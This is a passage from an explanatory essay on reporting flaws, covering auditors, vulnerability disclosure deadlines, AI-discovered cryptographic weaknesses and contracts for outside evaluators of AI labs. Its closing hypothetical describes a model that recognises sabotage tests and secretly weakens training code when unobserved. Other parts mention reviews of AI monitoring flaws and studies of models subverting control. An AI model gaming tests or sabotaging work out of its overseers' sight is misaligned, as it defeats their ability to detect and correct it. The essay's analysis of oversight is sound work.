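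Legal protection should cover honest mistakes, or reviewers will wait until they are certain before speaking up. Section 10A protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they tell the SEC, even if some of their conclusions are wrong. It also penalises wilful silence, which matters because protection alone would leave an auditor with a commercial reason to keep a client happy.

The final feature is escalation, or taking a concern to a higher or outside authority when the first recipient does not act. Section 10A makes this nearly automatic, because the auditor must make its own report if it receives no notice from the company's board. A trial board can generally only recommend. That was enough in CAST, where the steering committee accepted the board's advice, but a board whose sponsor refuses to listen needs another authority to report to.

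An evaluator and a developer can write most of these features into a contract. They can name a recipient for warnings, agree on thresholds and deadlines, and allow the evaluator to contact a regulator if the developer ignores a warning. But a contract cannot give the regulator the power to delay a release, or protect the evaluator from lawsuits by people who never signed it. Those powers and protections need legislation, such as a law requiring audits of AI developers.

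## Reporting flaws in software, cryptography and AI models

Auditors and trial monitors have rules for whom to tell about a problem, but someone who finds a flaw in a company's software may be a customer, an academic or a hobbyist, and often has no agreement with the company. Security researchers have developed a routine called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes the flaw after it is fixed or a deadline passes. AI researchers are now trying to adapt this routine for flaws in AI models.

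### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially written email can take over any computer that opens it in a certain program. The program's maker, or vendor, has tested it properly and thinks it is safe. Coordinated disclosure then has five steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw to the vendor privately, with enough detail for the vendor to reproduce it.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report and checks it. If nobody answers, the researcher can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University.
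3. The researcher or coordinator sets a date for publication. The clock usually starts with the report or the first attempt at contact, so a vendor can't gain time by ignoring its email.
4. The vendor writes a patch, which is an update that removes the flaw, and sends it to users.
5. The researcher, vendor or coordinator publishes an account of the flaw. It usually carries a CVE number, a standard label that lets everyone check they are discussing the same flaw.

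According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the coordinator's staff try to verify a report before contacting the vendor, and may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or they lack time.

The fourth step can take longer than it appears. Tim Willis of Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, points out that many products contain parts from other companies. A chipmaker may fix its code promptly, but a phone's owner stays at risk until the manufacturer adds the fix to its update and the owner installs it. Willis (2025) calls the first part of this delay the "upstream patch gap". A business that builds a product on another company's AI model can face the same delay.

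### Who should control the timing

Supporters of full disclosure want the finder to publish everything immediately. Users can then protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature, and the vendor can't pretend that nothing is wrong. But attackers also learn about the flaw before there is a patch. Vendors have often preferred to choose the publication date themselves, which keeps the flaw from attackers for longer but lets a slow vendor silence the finder indefinitely.

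A fixed deadline gives the vendor time to write a patch but doesn't let it veto publication. CERT/CC adopted a 45-day rule in October 2000 and still uses it. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, so a shorter limit wouldn't realistically help. It also argues against waiting indefinitely for a patch. Other people often find and publish the same flaws, sometimes with working attack code, and researchers who see no responsible route to publication may go public to force the vendor to act.

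Secrecy protects users less when attackers already know about a flaw. Google (2015) defended disclosure deadlines partly by arguing that attackers spend far more on finding flaws than defenders do, so skilled attackers often know about a flaw in an important target before the defender finds it.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that attackers who know about a flaw will cause losses of 50 before the patch is ready if users are unaware of it, but only 20 if users have been able to take precautions. Let *q* be the probability that attackers already know. Publishing makes sure that they know, but it also alerts users:

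Expected loss from publishing = 20.

Expected loss from silence = 50q.

Publishing is better when *q* is above 0.4. If someone finds evidence of an attack, *q* is 1, and silence leads to losses 30 higher than publishing does. That is a good reason for much shorter deadlines once attacks have begun. But if users can do so little to protect themselves that publishing leads to losses of 45, publishing is better only when *q* is above 0.9.

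### Whether publication speeds up patches

The example assumes that the patch will arrive on the same day either way. Supporters of disclosure think publicity makes vendors work faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, is the best-known test of this. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published security flaws, to measure how long vendors took to release patches before and after a flaw became public.

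They estimated that disclosure multiplied the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment by nearly two and a half. If an unpublished flaw had a 1% chance of being patched each day, the average wait would be 100 days, and 36% of such flaws would be patched within 45 days. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5%, the average wait would fall to 40 days, and 68% would be patched within 45 days. These daily chances are invented, and real ones vary between flaws and over time.

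Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, that open-source projects were quicker than other vendors, and that vendors responded more slowly to disclosures from sources other than CERT/CC. A second data set gave consistent results.

This is good evidence that vendors respond to publicity, but the flaws published early weren't chosen at random. Some may have become public because attackers were using them, and vendors would have hurried to fix those anyway. The data are also from the early 2000s, when many vendors had less experience with security reports. A faster patch doesn't necessarily mean fewer victims, because attackers can read the publication too.

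The study measures the effect of publishing, but a deadline also works through the threat of publishing. Google said in 2020 that 97.7% of the flaws Project Zero reported were being fixed within its 90-day limit, according to Security Magazine. That figure suggests 90 days is usually enough, but it can't show how many patches would have arrived in time without the threat.

### The limits in force now

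Project Zero normally gives a vendor 90 days to patch a flaw. If the patch arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. If not, it publishes on day 90. The team allows 14 more days if the vendor commits to finishing the patch within them, but these overlap with the 30 days for installing it, so the details still appear by day 120 (Google Project Zero, 2019). When the team finds that attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor has seven days, with a possible extension of up to three (Google Project Zero, policy page).

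The security company VulnCheck gives vendors more time but is less flexible. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rules out extensions, and the company refuses to join any reporting programme that forbids publication.

| | Usual limit | If attackers are using the flaw | More time for the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days | 14 days, or 3 if attackers are using the flaw |
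| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably shorter, with no fixed number | Longer for difficult changes, such as a new standard |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days | None |

In July 2025 Project Zero started a trial in which it tells the public that a flaw exists before explaining how it works. Within about a week of reporting a flaw privately, the team names the vendor and the affected product and says when the 90 days will end. Willis describes this as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", and hopes it will prompt companies that use the vendor's code to ask for the fix. An AI evaluator could similarly announce that it has sent a developer a serious finding about a named model. Announcing a finding that turned out to be wrong might harm the developer, so this approach would suit findings that the evaluator has already checked.

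### What European law requires of manufacturers

These policies are voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes some reporting a legal duty. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU have had to report attacks that use a flaw in their product and severe incidents affecting its security, such as a break-in to the system that sends out its updates.

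The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the event, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available for a flaw under attack, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. The manufacturer submits the reports through one website to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and if it is too slow, the national team may do so.

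Most of the flaws researchers report fall outside these duties. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a flaw doesn't trigger a mandatory report if nobody has evidence of an attack. A manufacturer that learns from a researcher about a severe but unused flaw may therefore keep it from the authorities while it works on a patch. This makes some sense, because a central store of unpatched flaws would be an attractive target for spies. But it means the authorities usually hear about a flaw only after someone has used it.

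The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a customer's complaint or a news story can start the period within which a manufacturer must report, although the European Commission's guidance lets the manufacturer first make a quick assessment, until it is reasonably certain. Someone who sends a manufacturer good evidence of an attack therefore makes it much harder for the company to keep saying it didn't know.

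The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers AI models unevenly. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*, software that people reach only through a browser isn't a product under the act. But a product can include the online services behind it if the manufacturer is responsible for them and the product needs them to work. So the act might cover a chatbot in a downloaded app, but it doesn't seem to cover the same chatbot on a website. Even in an app, a model that gives dangerous medical advice without having been attacked probably wouldn't trigger a report, because the act is about security.

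### HAWK, a signature scheme that nobody was using yet

The same problem is harder in cryptography, because a flaw may lie in the mathematics, where no patch can remove it. Two cases from 2026 show how much the choice of whom to tell depends on who relies on the flawed method.

HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message came from whoever holds a secret key. The standards agency NIST wanted methods that would resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when, in 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos Preview work on it. The model found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography.

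HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK starts with a simple lattice and disguises it with a secret transformation, and anyone who can undo the disguise can forge signatures. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make the disguise much easier to undo. They had not shown that an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK, but the model found one. The attack paper by Straznickas and Weis (2026) shows that the remaining work is to find shortest vectors, the shortest steps between points, in a lattice of dimension *n*/2 + 1, which is 257 for HAWK-512, where *n* is 512. The work required by the best known methods grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension makes an attack far easier.

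The expected work to attack HAWK-256, a small version intended as a target for researchers, fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's code should recover a key in under four hours on a large server. The versions meant for real use remained impractical to attack, but they were weaker than their designers had said.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. By then they had known about the attack for at least four weeks and had helped to verify it. They could have restored the lost security by doubling the size of the keys, but HAWK would then have been too inefficient to compete with its rivals.

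The parties acting here were the designers and NIST, which was considering the scheme on the basis of its claimed strength. Their mistake looks reasonable. The designers knew that their push for efficiency carried some risk, but earlier attacks had come close without succeeding. Leo Ducas, one of the designers, said that they "went one step too far". In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent judged that the earlier work had lacked only one modest step. According to the article, a human reached similar results later the same week. If that person was working independently, Anthropic couldn't have kept the attack to itself for much longer.

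Telling the designers first was easy to justify. They understood the scheme best and could withdraw it, and nobody was using HAWK, so the delay in telling others exposed no one to attack. The main drawback was that other experts may have spent part of the summer studying a scheme that was about to be withdrawn. The designers could check the attack themselves. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out that an attack of this kind is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it forges signatures.

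Other findings are much harder to check. The same model found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The finder must then either send a claim it can't yet vouch for or stay silent while it checks. For something people rely on every day, it is probably better to report early and state how much remains unverified, as long as the recipient has the staff to help check it.

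### Weaknesses in cryptography that people were using

Anthropic ended its July announcement by asking what researchers should do if a model found a flaw that had an immediate effect on real systems. OpenAI and Anthropic faced a version of this problem within months. On 5 December 2026 they announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the faults were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected methods, explain how they had found the weaknesses or give the exact dates.

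This time the acting parties included almost everyone who sends private data over the internet. Banks, hospitals and browser makers had good reason to trust methods that experts had studied for years. The weaknesses were in the mathematics, which no single vendor could withdraw, so the remedy was to move huge numbers of systems to newer standards that the weaknesses don't affect. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to take several years to move their own systems, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

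That explains why the recipients differed. HAWK's designers could remove the danger alone, whereas a government can press agencies and companies to replace their cryptography together, and can keep the weakness secret while they do. In the terms of the invented example, users could do little to protect themselves quickly, so publishing the details would have been worthwhile only if attackers almost certainly knew them already. But secrecy has a limit here too, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they find the weakness. Replacing the cryptography later won't protect messages they have already copied.

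Announcing that a weakness existed while withholding the details was a sensible compromise. It gave organisations a reason to act quickly without showing attackers how to exploit the weakness. But an organisation that doesn't know which methods are affected can't tell which of its systems to replace first, and the announcement may still encourage other researchers to look for the weakness.

The choice to report to the National Security Agency (NSA) is more doubtful, because the agency advises on protecting American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, and so might have a use for an unpublished weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no publication date and are withholding the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how promptly they reported or how long the secrecy will last. Project Zero publishes this information for ordinary flaws so that delays are visible. In this case,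 a committee of independent cryptographers could have checked the timetable without learning the methods.

The technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called a discovery by the AI companies new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises German and British press reports. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites The New York Times as reporting that the NSA then asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, but according to HeadTopics, the agency wanted them to continue only with small teams that worked closely with it.

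The companies replied in their statement that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies found weaknesses separately, which supports this, since a third group with a comparable model might do the same. Limiting the work to a small team under close supervision is a reasonable precaution, but a complete stop would be harder to defend, because the companies would be choosing not to learn about dangers that others might find.

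### Flaws in AI models

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and 32 co-authors, proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI models. Longpre said in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) that people currently either email the developer and never hear about the flaw again, or shame the developer on social media.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel first propose a standard report form. The finder names the model and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and says which of the developer's policies it breaks. AI models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, so Longpre and Appel also recommend stating how often the bad result appears. A report that a model explained how to make a poison in 40 out of 50 attempts is much more useful than a screenshot of one attempt,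 and the developer can use it to check whether a later version does better.

The form goes together with rules of engagement for testers, who must not harm users, must protect people's privacy and must report their findings responsibly. In return, the developer offers a safe harbour, promising not to sue or punish anyone who follows the rules. Researchers have reason to want this promise in writing, because many developers' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection, and a broad reading of such terms can cover ordinary safety testing. A developer can also close a researcher's account, which may end a project as effectively as a lawsuit.

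Under the proposal, a developer could not act against a tester without evidence that the tester broke the rules. This is better than relying on the developer's goodwill, but the developer still writes the rules and is the first to judge whether someone has broken them. The developer's promise also can't bind anyone else, such as a prosecutor or a company whose data the tester reached by accident.

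The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would be especially useful for flaws that several developers' models share. It would receive each report and pass it to the developers, app makers, hosting sites and government agencies that need it, and later to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would decide how long to delay public release and handle requests for more time.

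Disclosure deadlines for ordinary software don't fully suit AI. When a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can add a filter for every user within hours, so 90 days may be far too long. If it has released the model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies, and publishing a way round the safeguards may help attackers for as long as people use them. It can also be unclear whether a developer has fixed a flaw, because a filter may block the exact prompts in the report but not slightly different ones. A finder should therefore leave some test prompts out of the report and try them after the developer announces a fix.

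### What developers had adopted by late 2026

Developers have adopted parts of this system, and paying for reports is among the more popular. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered rewards to outsiders who find ways round their models' safeguards, but these programmes often cover only certain dangers. OpenAI also chose the participants in its 2025 reward programme for biological risks and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. A researcher who followed VulnCheck's policy could not have taken part.

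The broadest safe harbour is probably the one in the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. A developer that signs must give suitable outside evaluators free access to its riskiest models. It must not retaliate against them, through lawsuits or technical measures, for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. The developer normally can't delay publication for more than 30 working days after it hears about a finding, which is about six weeks and close to CERT/CC's 45 days.

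This is progress because it gives evaluators a right to publish as well as a promise that they won't be sued. But it only protects evaluators the developer has accepted, which may exclude a student who happens to find a flaw at home. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for other businesses to reward people who report flaws, tried to cover this wider group with a standard promise to protect good-faith AI research, which applies only where a developer adopts it.

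The coordination centre has made the least visible progress. In April 2025 the research team was planning a prototype website and talking to possible partners about a pilot. CERT/CC's parent institute has had a team for AI security incidents since 2023, so some of the necessary skills already exist. But Longpre and colleagues want the centre to handle more than security, and developers have no general legal duty to join such a centre or act on the reports it sends. Until a centre has wide support, a finder who believes a flaw affects several models should report it to each developer separately.

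### Developers reporting to governments and to one another

AI developers often make the most important discoveries themselves. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share safety-critical findings with governments, other developers and independent experts. Details of how a company trains its models would go only to governments, because rivals could exploit them. Developers would tell all three groups about test results, accidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Accident reports would describe what happened without revealing how the model works.

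A developer would receive such reports only if it contributed its own. This rule gives developers a reason to share what they find. It works well for lessons about how to test a model, but less well for urgent warnings. If one developer discovers that a simple trick gets a rival's model to explain how to spread a disease, withholding the warning because the rival hasn't joined would endanger the people who might catch it. Such warnings should go to any developer whose model is affected.

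Kolt and colleagues recognise that companies may fear lawsuits and bad publicity. They suggest removing the developer's name from reports that go to competitors, and passing laws that protect companies from liability for taking part. They also suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually while they keep reporting. A stricter version would be a law that penalises false reports. Such a law would also need to require the tests, much as section 10A requires auditors to look for illegal acts.

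Kolt and colleagues' list of reportable findings includes a model that discovers new flaws in cryptographic products, and they would send such findings to other developers and experts as well as to governments. OpenAI and Anthropic were more cautious in December, and for a weakness this serious they were probably right to start with a smaller group. Kolt and colleagues also say a government recipient needs the ability to keep secrets, technical knowledge, the power to act, and independence. The US government meets the first three better than most organisations, but its intelligence work makes the fourth less certain.

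Developers have already shared findings with each other on a small scale. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable than its own models in simulated misuse. Each company had a commercial interest in finding fault with the other, which is a good incentive to look hard but also a reason for readers to check the methods.

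### Does a finder have to report at all?

Coordinated disclosure mostly guides people who have already decided to report a flaw. CERT/CC recommends that finders make a good-faith effort to contact the vendor, but it can't compel them to report anything. In many countries a finder can sell a flaw to a broker, who may sell it to a government that plans to use it. This is a clear case of what Cicero called concealment, because the seller's profit depends on the vendor and its users not knowing about the flaw.

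The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act takes a similar approach to outsiders. Anyone "may" report a flaw to a national response team or ENISA. The act protects reporters' confidentiality, and reporting alone can't increase their liability. The official website can't yet take these voluntary reports but will in a later phase, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

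From December 2027, the act will impose a duty to tell others about their mistakes. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component made by another company must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, and must share the fix if it has written one. Importers and distributors must tell the manufacturer about flaws they learn of in its products. The duty doesn't depend on a lawsuit, a special relationship of trust or evidence of an attack, and it applies even if the component's maker has been perfectly careful.

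All these parties make money by bringing the product to market, so it is fair to ask them to help make it safe. Independent researchers have no such role. A legal duty to report every flaw would also be a poor idea, because AI models now find flaws faster than people can check and fix them, and vendors would have to pick out the urgent reports from a mass of trivial ones. A narrower law could require a report only when the finder has strong evidence of grave danger. It would be easier to impose a duty on evaluators under contract, since they have already agreed to look for flaws.

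People have a moral duty to warn even without such a law, and coordinated disclosure puts many more of them in the position of the carpenter at the bridge. Someone who finds a flaw and has a reporting address, a standard form and a promise that nobody will sue can warn the developer in an afternoon, and has little excuse for keeping quiet about a grave danger. If the developer instead threatens researchers or closes their accounts, speaking up is riskier for them and their duty is weaker. The developer is then partly to blame for their silence, and has less right to call its mistake reasonable because it discouraged the people who could have corrected it.

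## Evaluators working under contract with AI companies

An evaluator that tests a model before release has signed a contract that usually requires secrecy, whereas a student who finds a flaw in a chatbot has usually agreed only to the terms of service. The secrecy requirement becomes a problem when the developer doesn't act on a private warning, or when people outside the company are in danger and don't know it.

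### What OpenAI's testers may say

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers may use their results for non-commercial research, but OpenAI must first approve any publication or disclosure in writing. Under the contracts, OpenAI's confidential information includes the contract terms, the testers' own work, anything an unreleased model produces, and what testers learn about OpenAI's business and technology.

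Suppose a tester gets an unreleased model to write working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The transcript is the best evidence of the danger, but it is confidential. The tester can send it to OpenAI immediately but needs permission to send it to anyone else. One excerpt lifts confidentiality for results from a version OpenAI has released publicly, but not from earlier versions. The tester might therefore have to wait for the launch and repeat the test before telling the public, and by then anyone could ask the model for the same instructions.

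OpenAI's contract excerpts let testers make disclosures that a law or court order requires, as long as they try to limit what they reveal and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The excerpts contain no exception for a serious danger. A tester who reported a danger to a regulator could therefore still be breaking the contract if the law only permitted the report, while a report that the law required would fit the exception. OpenAI describes the excerpts as illustrative, so some of its contracts may allow more disclosure.

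OpenAI reviews evaluators' reports to protect confidential information and check facts, and it has let several evaluators publish after review. Checking facts is reasonable, since an evaluator can misread a result, but a company can correct mistakes without having the power to block a report. OpenAI also offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. Testers therefore aren't paid more for a favorable finding, but they may still have a reason to soften a critical one if they hope to be hired again.

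### What evaluators promise their readers

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could help people cause biological harm, follows AEF-1, a published standard it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, which SecureBio then removes, but they cannot have a result removed for making them look bad. If something is missing, SecureBio tells readers whether the gap materially affects its conclusions.

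SecureBio also discloses who paid for the work and says when it had too little access to judge a risk. It publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't quote its findings out of context. The Forum has set similar minimum conditions for evaluators working inside companies. According to Charnock and colleagues, these include full editorial control and a ban on payments that depend on the outcome.

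A Canadian government post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is more specific about who should hear what. It recommends being as open as possible by default, but separates three audiences:

- The public should learn what the evaluation was for, how it worked, which version of the model it covered, how uncertain the results are and whether the evaluator has a conflict of interest.
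- Trusted bodies, such as governments and evaluation networks, may receive more sensitive material under suitable controls.
- Developers may need everything, including the details of each vulnerability, so that they can fix it.

The post advises evaluators not to publish methods for bypassing safeguards, or questions and answers about making weapons. It also recommends giving almost every result a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance. For example, if a model succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that succeeds on 87 may be no better. An evaluator that warns of a rise from 83 to 87 as if it were certain could cause a needless delay.

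An evaluator's contract may prevent it from following the Canadian advice. The Canadian post suggests that evaluators could send details of a safeguard's weakness to a government institute, but OpenAI's published terms would require the company's approval for this. Both the post and SecureBio's principles deal mainly with the reports evaluators write once their work is finished. They give little guidance to an evaluator that finds something alarming halfway through, tells the developer and gets no useful reply.

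### From outside tests to desks inside the company

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The danger may also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and an evaluator can't check these by sending the model questions.

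METR piloted an embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. It shared the findings privately with the company and later included some of them in a public report on four developers. The report did not need the developers' approval, but METR noted that it had removed some supporting context without marking every omission.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, then investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then agreed to two more visits to clear up questions about earlier drafts, for a total of six days. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the scope and terms of the work. But the report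 explained the limits on access and how much the removals mattered, so readers could at least judge how far to trust it.

A separate review of OpenAI's monitoring, from 21 July to 11 August, had stricter terms. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose any removals. This arrangement worked well for warning OpenAI, which said it had fixed the faults affecting its production safeguards. It was much less useful for informing the public, because the evaluators had not checked the fixes and readers couldn't tell what the summary left out.

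In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators permanently, with desks, company laptops and much the same permissions as its own risk assessors. Under his proposal, Anthropic could remove information from a report if it was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to someone else or a security risk, but not because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September.

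Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in the negotiations that followed, both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give six METR employees office space and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

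Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that material and give the public reasoned conclusions about the risks. This works only if the public has reason to think the evaluators would report bad news, which is why the right to question a redaction is valuable.

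Most evaluators have less freedom than METR. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at that level for its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio promises in its principles that no developer will control the wording of its reports, but Anthropic can still block publication of this review.

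### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Each has its own task:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A broader review of monitoring depends on further agreement.
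- Transluce, a research lab, is examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The work will take six weeks, and both sides hope for a follow-up in early 2027.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

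Apollo Research has published the most about its terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. According to further details quoted by the blog thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to check them.

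Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to someone at Apollo over lunch that a monitor was off for a weekend during training. If Apollo finds a log showing the gap, it can use the log. If it finds nothing, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and the engineer could have misremembered which weekend it was. But the request may also help OpenAI work out who was talking, which would make other engineers more careful about what they tell Apollo. The rule restricts only what Apollo can publish, so it shouldn't stop Apollo from raising the matter with OpenAI straight away.

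OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Von Arx also says that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

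Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate and has given each different terms. This is a fair criticism of the access, but a bad result would be harder to hide under Apollo's terms than under the 2025 contracts, because Apollo can tell readers what is missing. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold data from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because the data might be unfavourable.

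Apollo has already used its right to complain. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said in December that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". As a result, the public at least knows why Apollo may be unable to answer its main questions.

| | What the developer can keep out of the public report | What the evaluator can tell readers about the gaps |
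|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | The whole report, by refusing approval | No stated right |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident | Any non-public information beyond the agreed scope and terms | How much the removals matter |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Sensitive information, with only a broad summary published | Nothing about specific removals |
| METR at Anthropic since October 2026 | Narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information | Public objections to a redaction |
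| Apollo at OpenAI since November 2026 | Confidential information, but not because it is unfavourable | How removals and refusals affect its conclusions |

### One serious finding and four ways to escalate it

An evaluator's right to publish in a few months is little use if the danger is ten days away. In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to let a new model write most of its training code, starting in ten days. The company has run 2,000 tests for sabotage and found none. An embedded evaluator then discovers that the model has learned to recognise those tests, and that in 400 tasks that didn't look like tests, it secretly weakened the code six times.

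The model sabotaged 1.5% of the tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 3.2%. At 10,000 tasks a week, the developer should expect around 150 acts of sabotage, and perhaps as few as 70 or as many as 320. The developer's mistake was reasonable, because its own evidence suggested the model was safe. The next step depends on which of the four escalation options described by Charnock and colleagues the contract includes.

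If there is no formal procedure, the evaluator tells its usual contact, who runs the team that designed the tests. He suspects that six failures are a quirk and plans to look into them after the launch. The evaluator has warned the developer, but nobody with the power to delay the launch has heard, just as the senior NASA officials never heard about the O-rings. Informal reporting can work when the company is keen to listen. METR's public account of its Anthropic pilot describes no escalation procedure, yet Anthropic fixed one fault within 24 hours of hearing about it.

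Under the second option, the contract names a senior employee responsible for safety, who must oversee the response. She receives the finding on day two, so she can't later claim that nobody told her. But she may lack the authority to stop a launch that the chief executive wants. If she approves the launch with extra monitoring that the evaluator believes would miss the sabotage, the evaluator has no one else to tell.

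The third option adds an oversight body, such as the board. On day four the evaluator sends the board its evidence and explains why it thinks the extra monitoring will fail. The board can order a delay if it is independent enough to disagree with management. The contract also has to define which findings justify going to the board, which Charnock and colleagues leave open. "Any evidence that a model has sabotaged its developer's work" would be clear enough here. This example is also a good argument for permanent access, because an evaluator whose visit ended on day three might never learn that the senior employee had chosen a weak fix.

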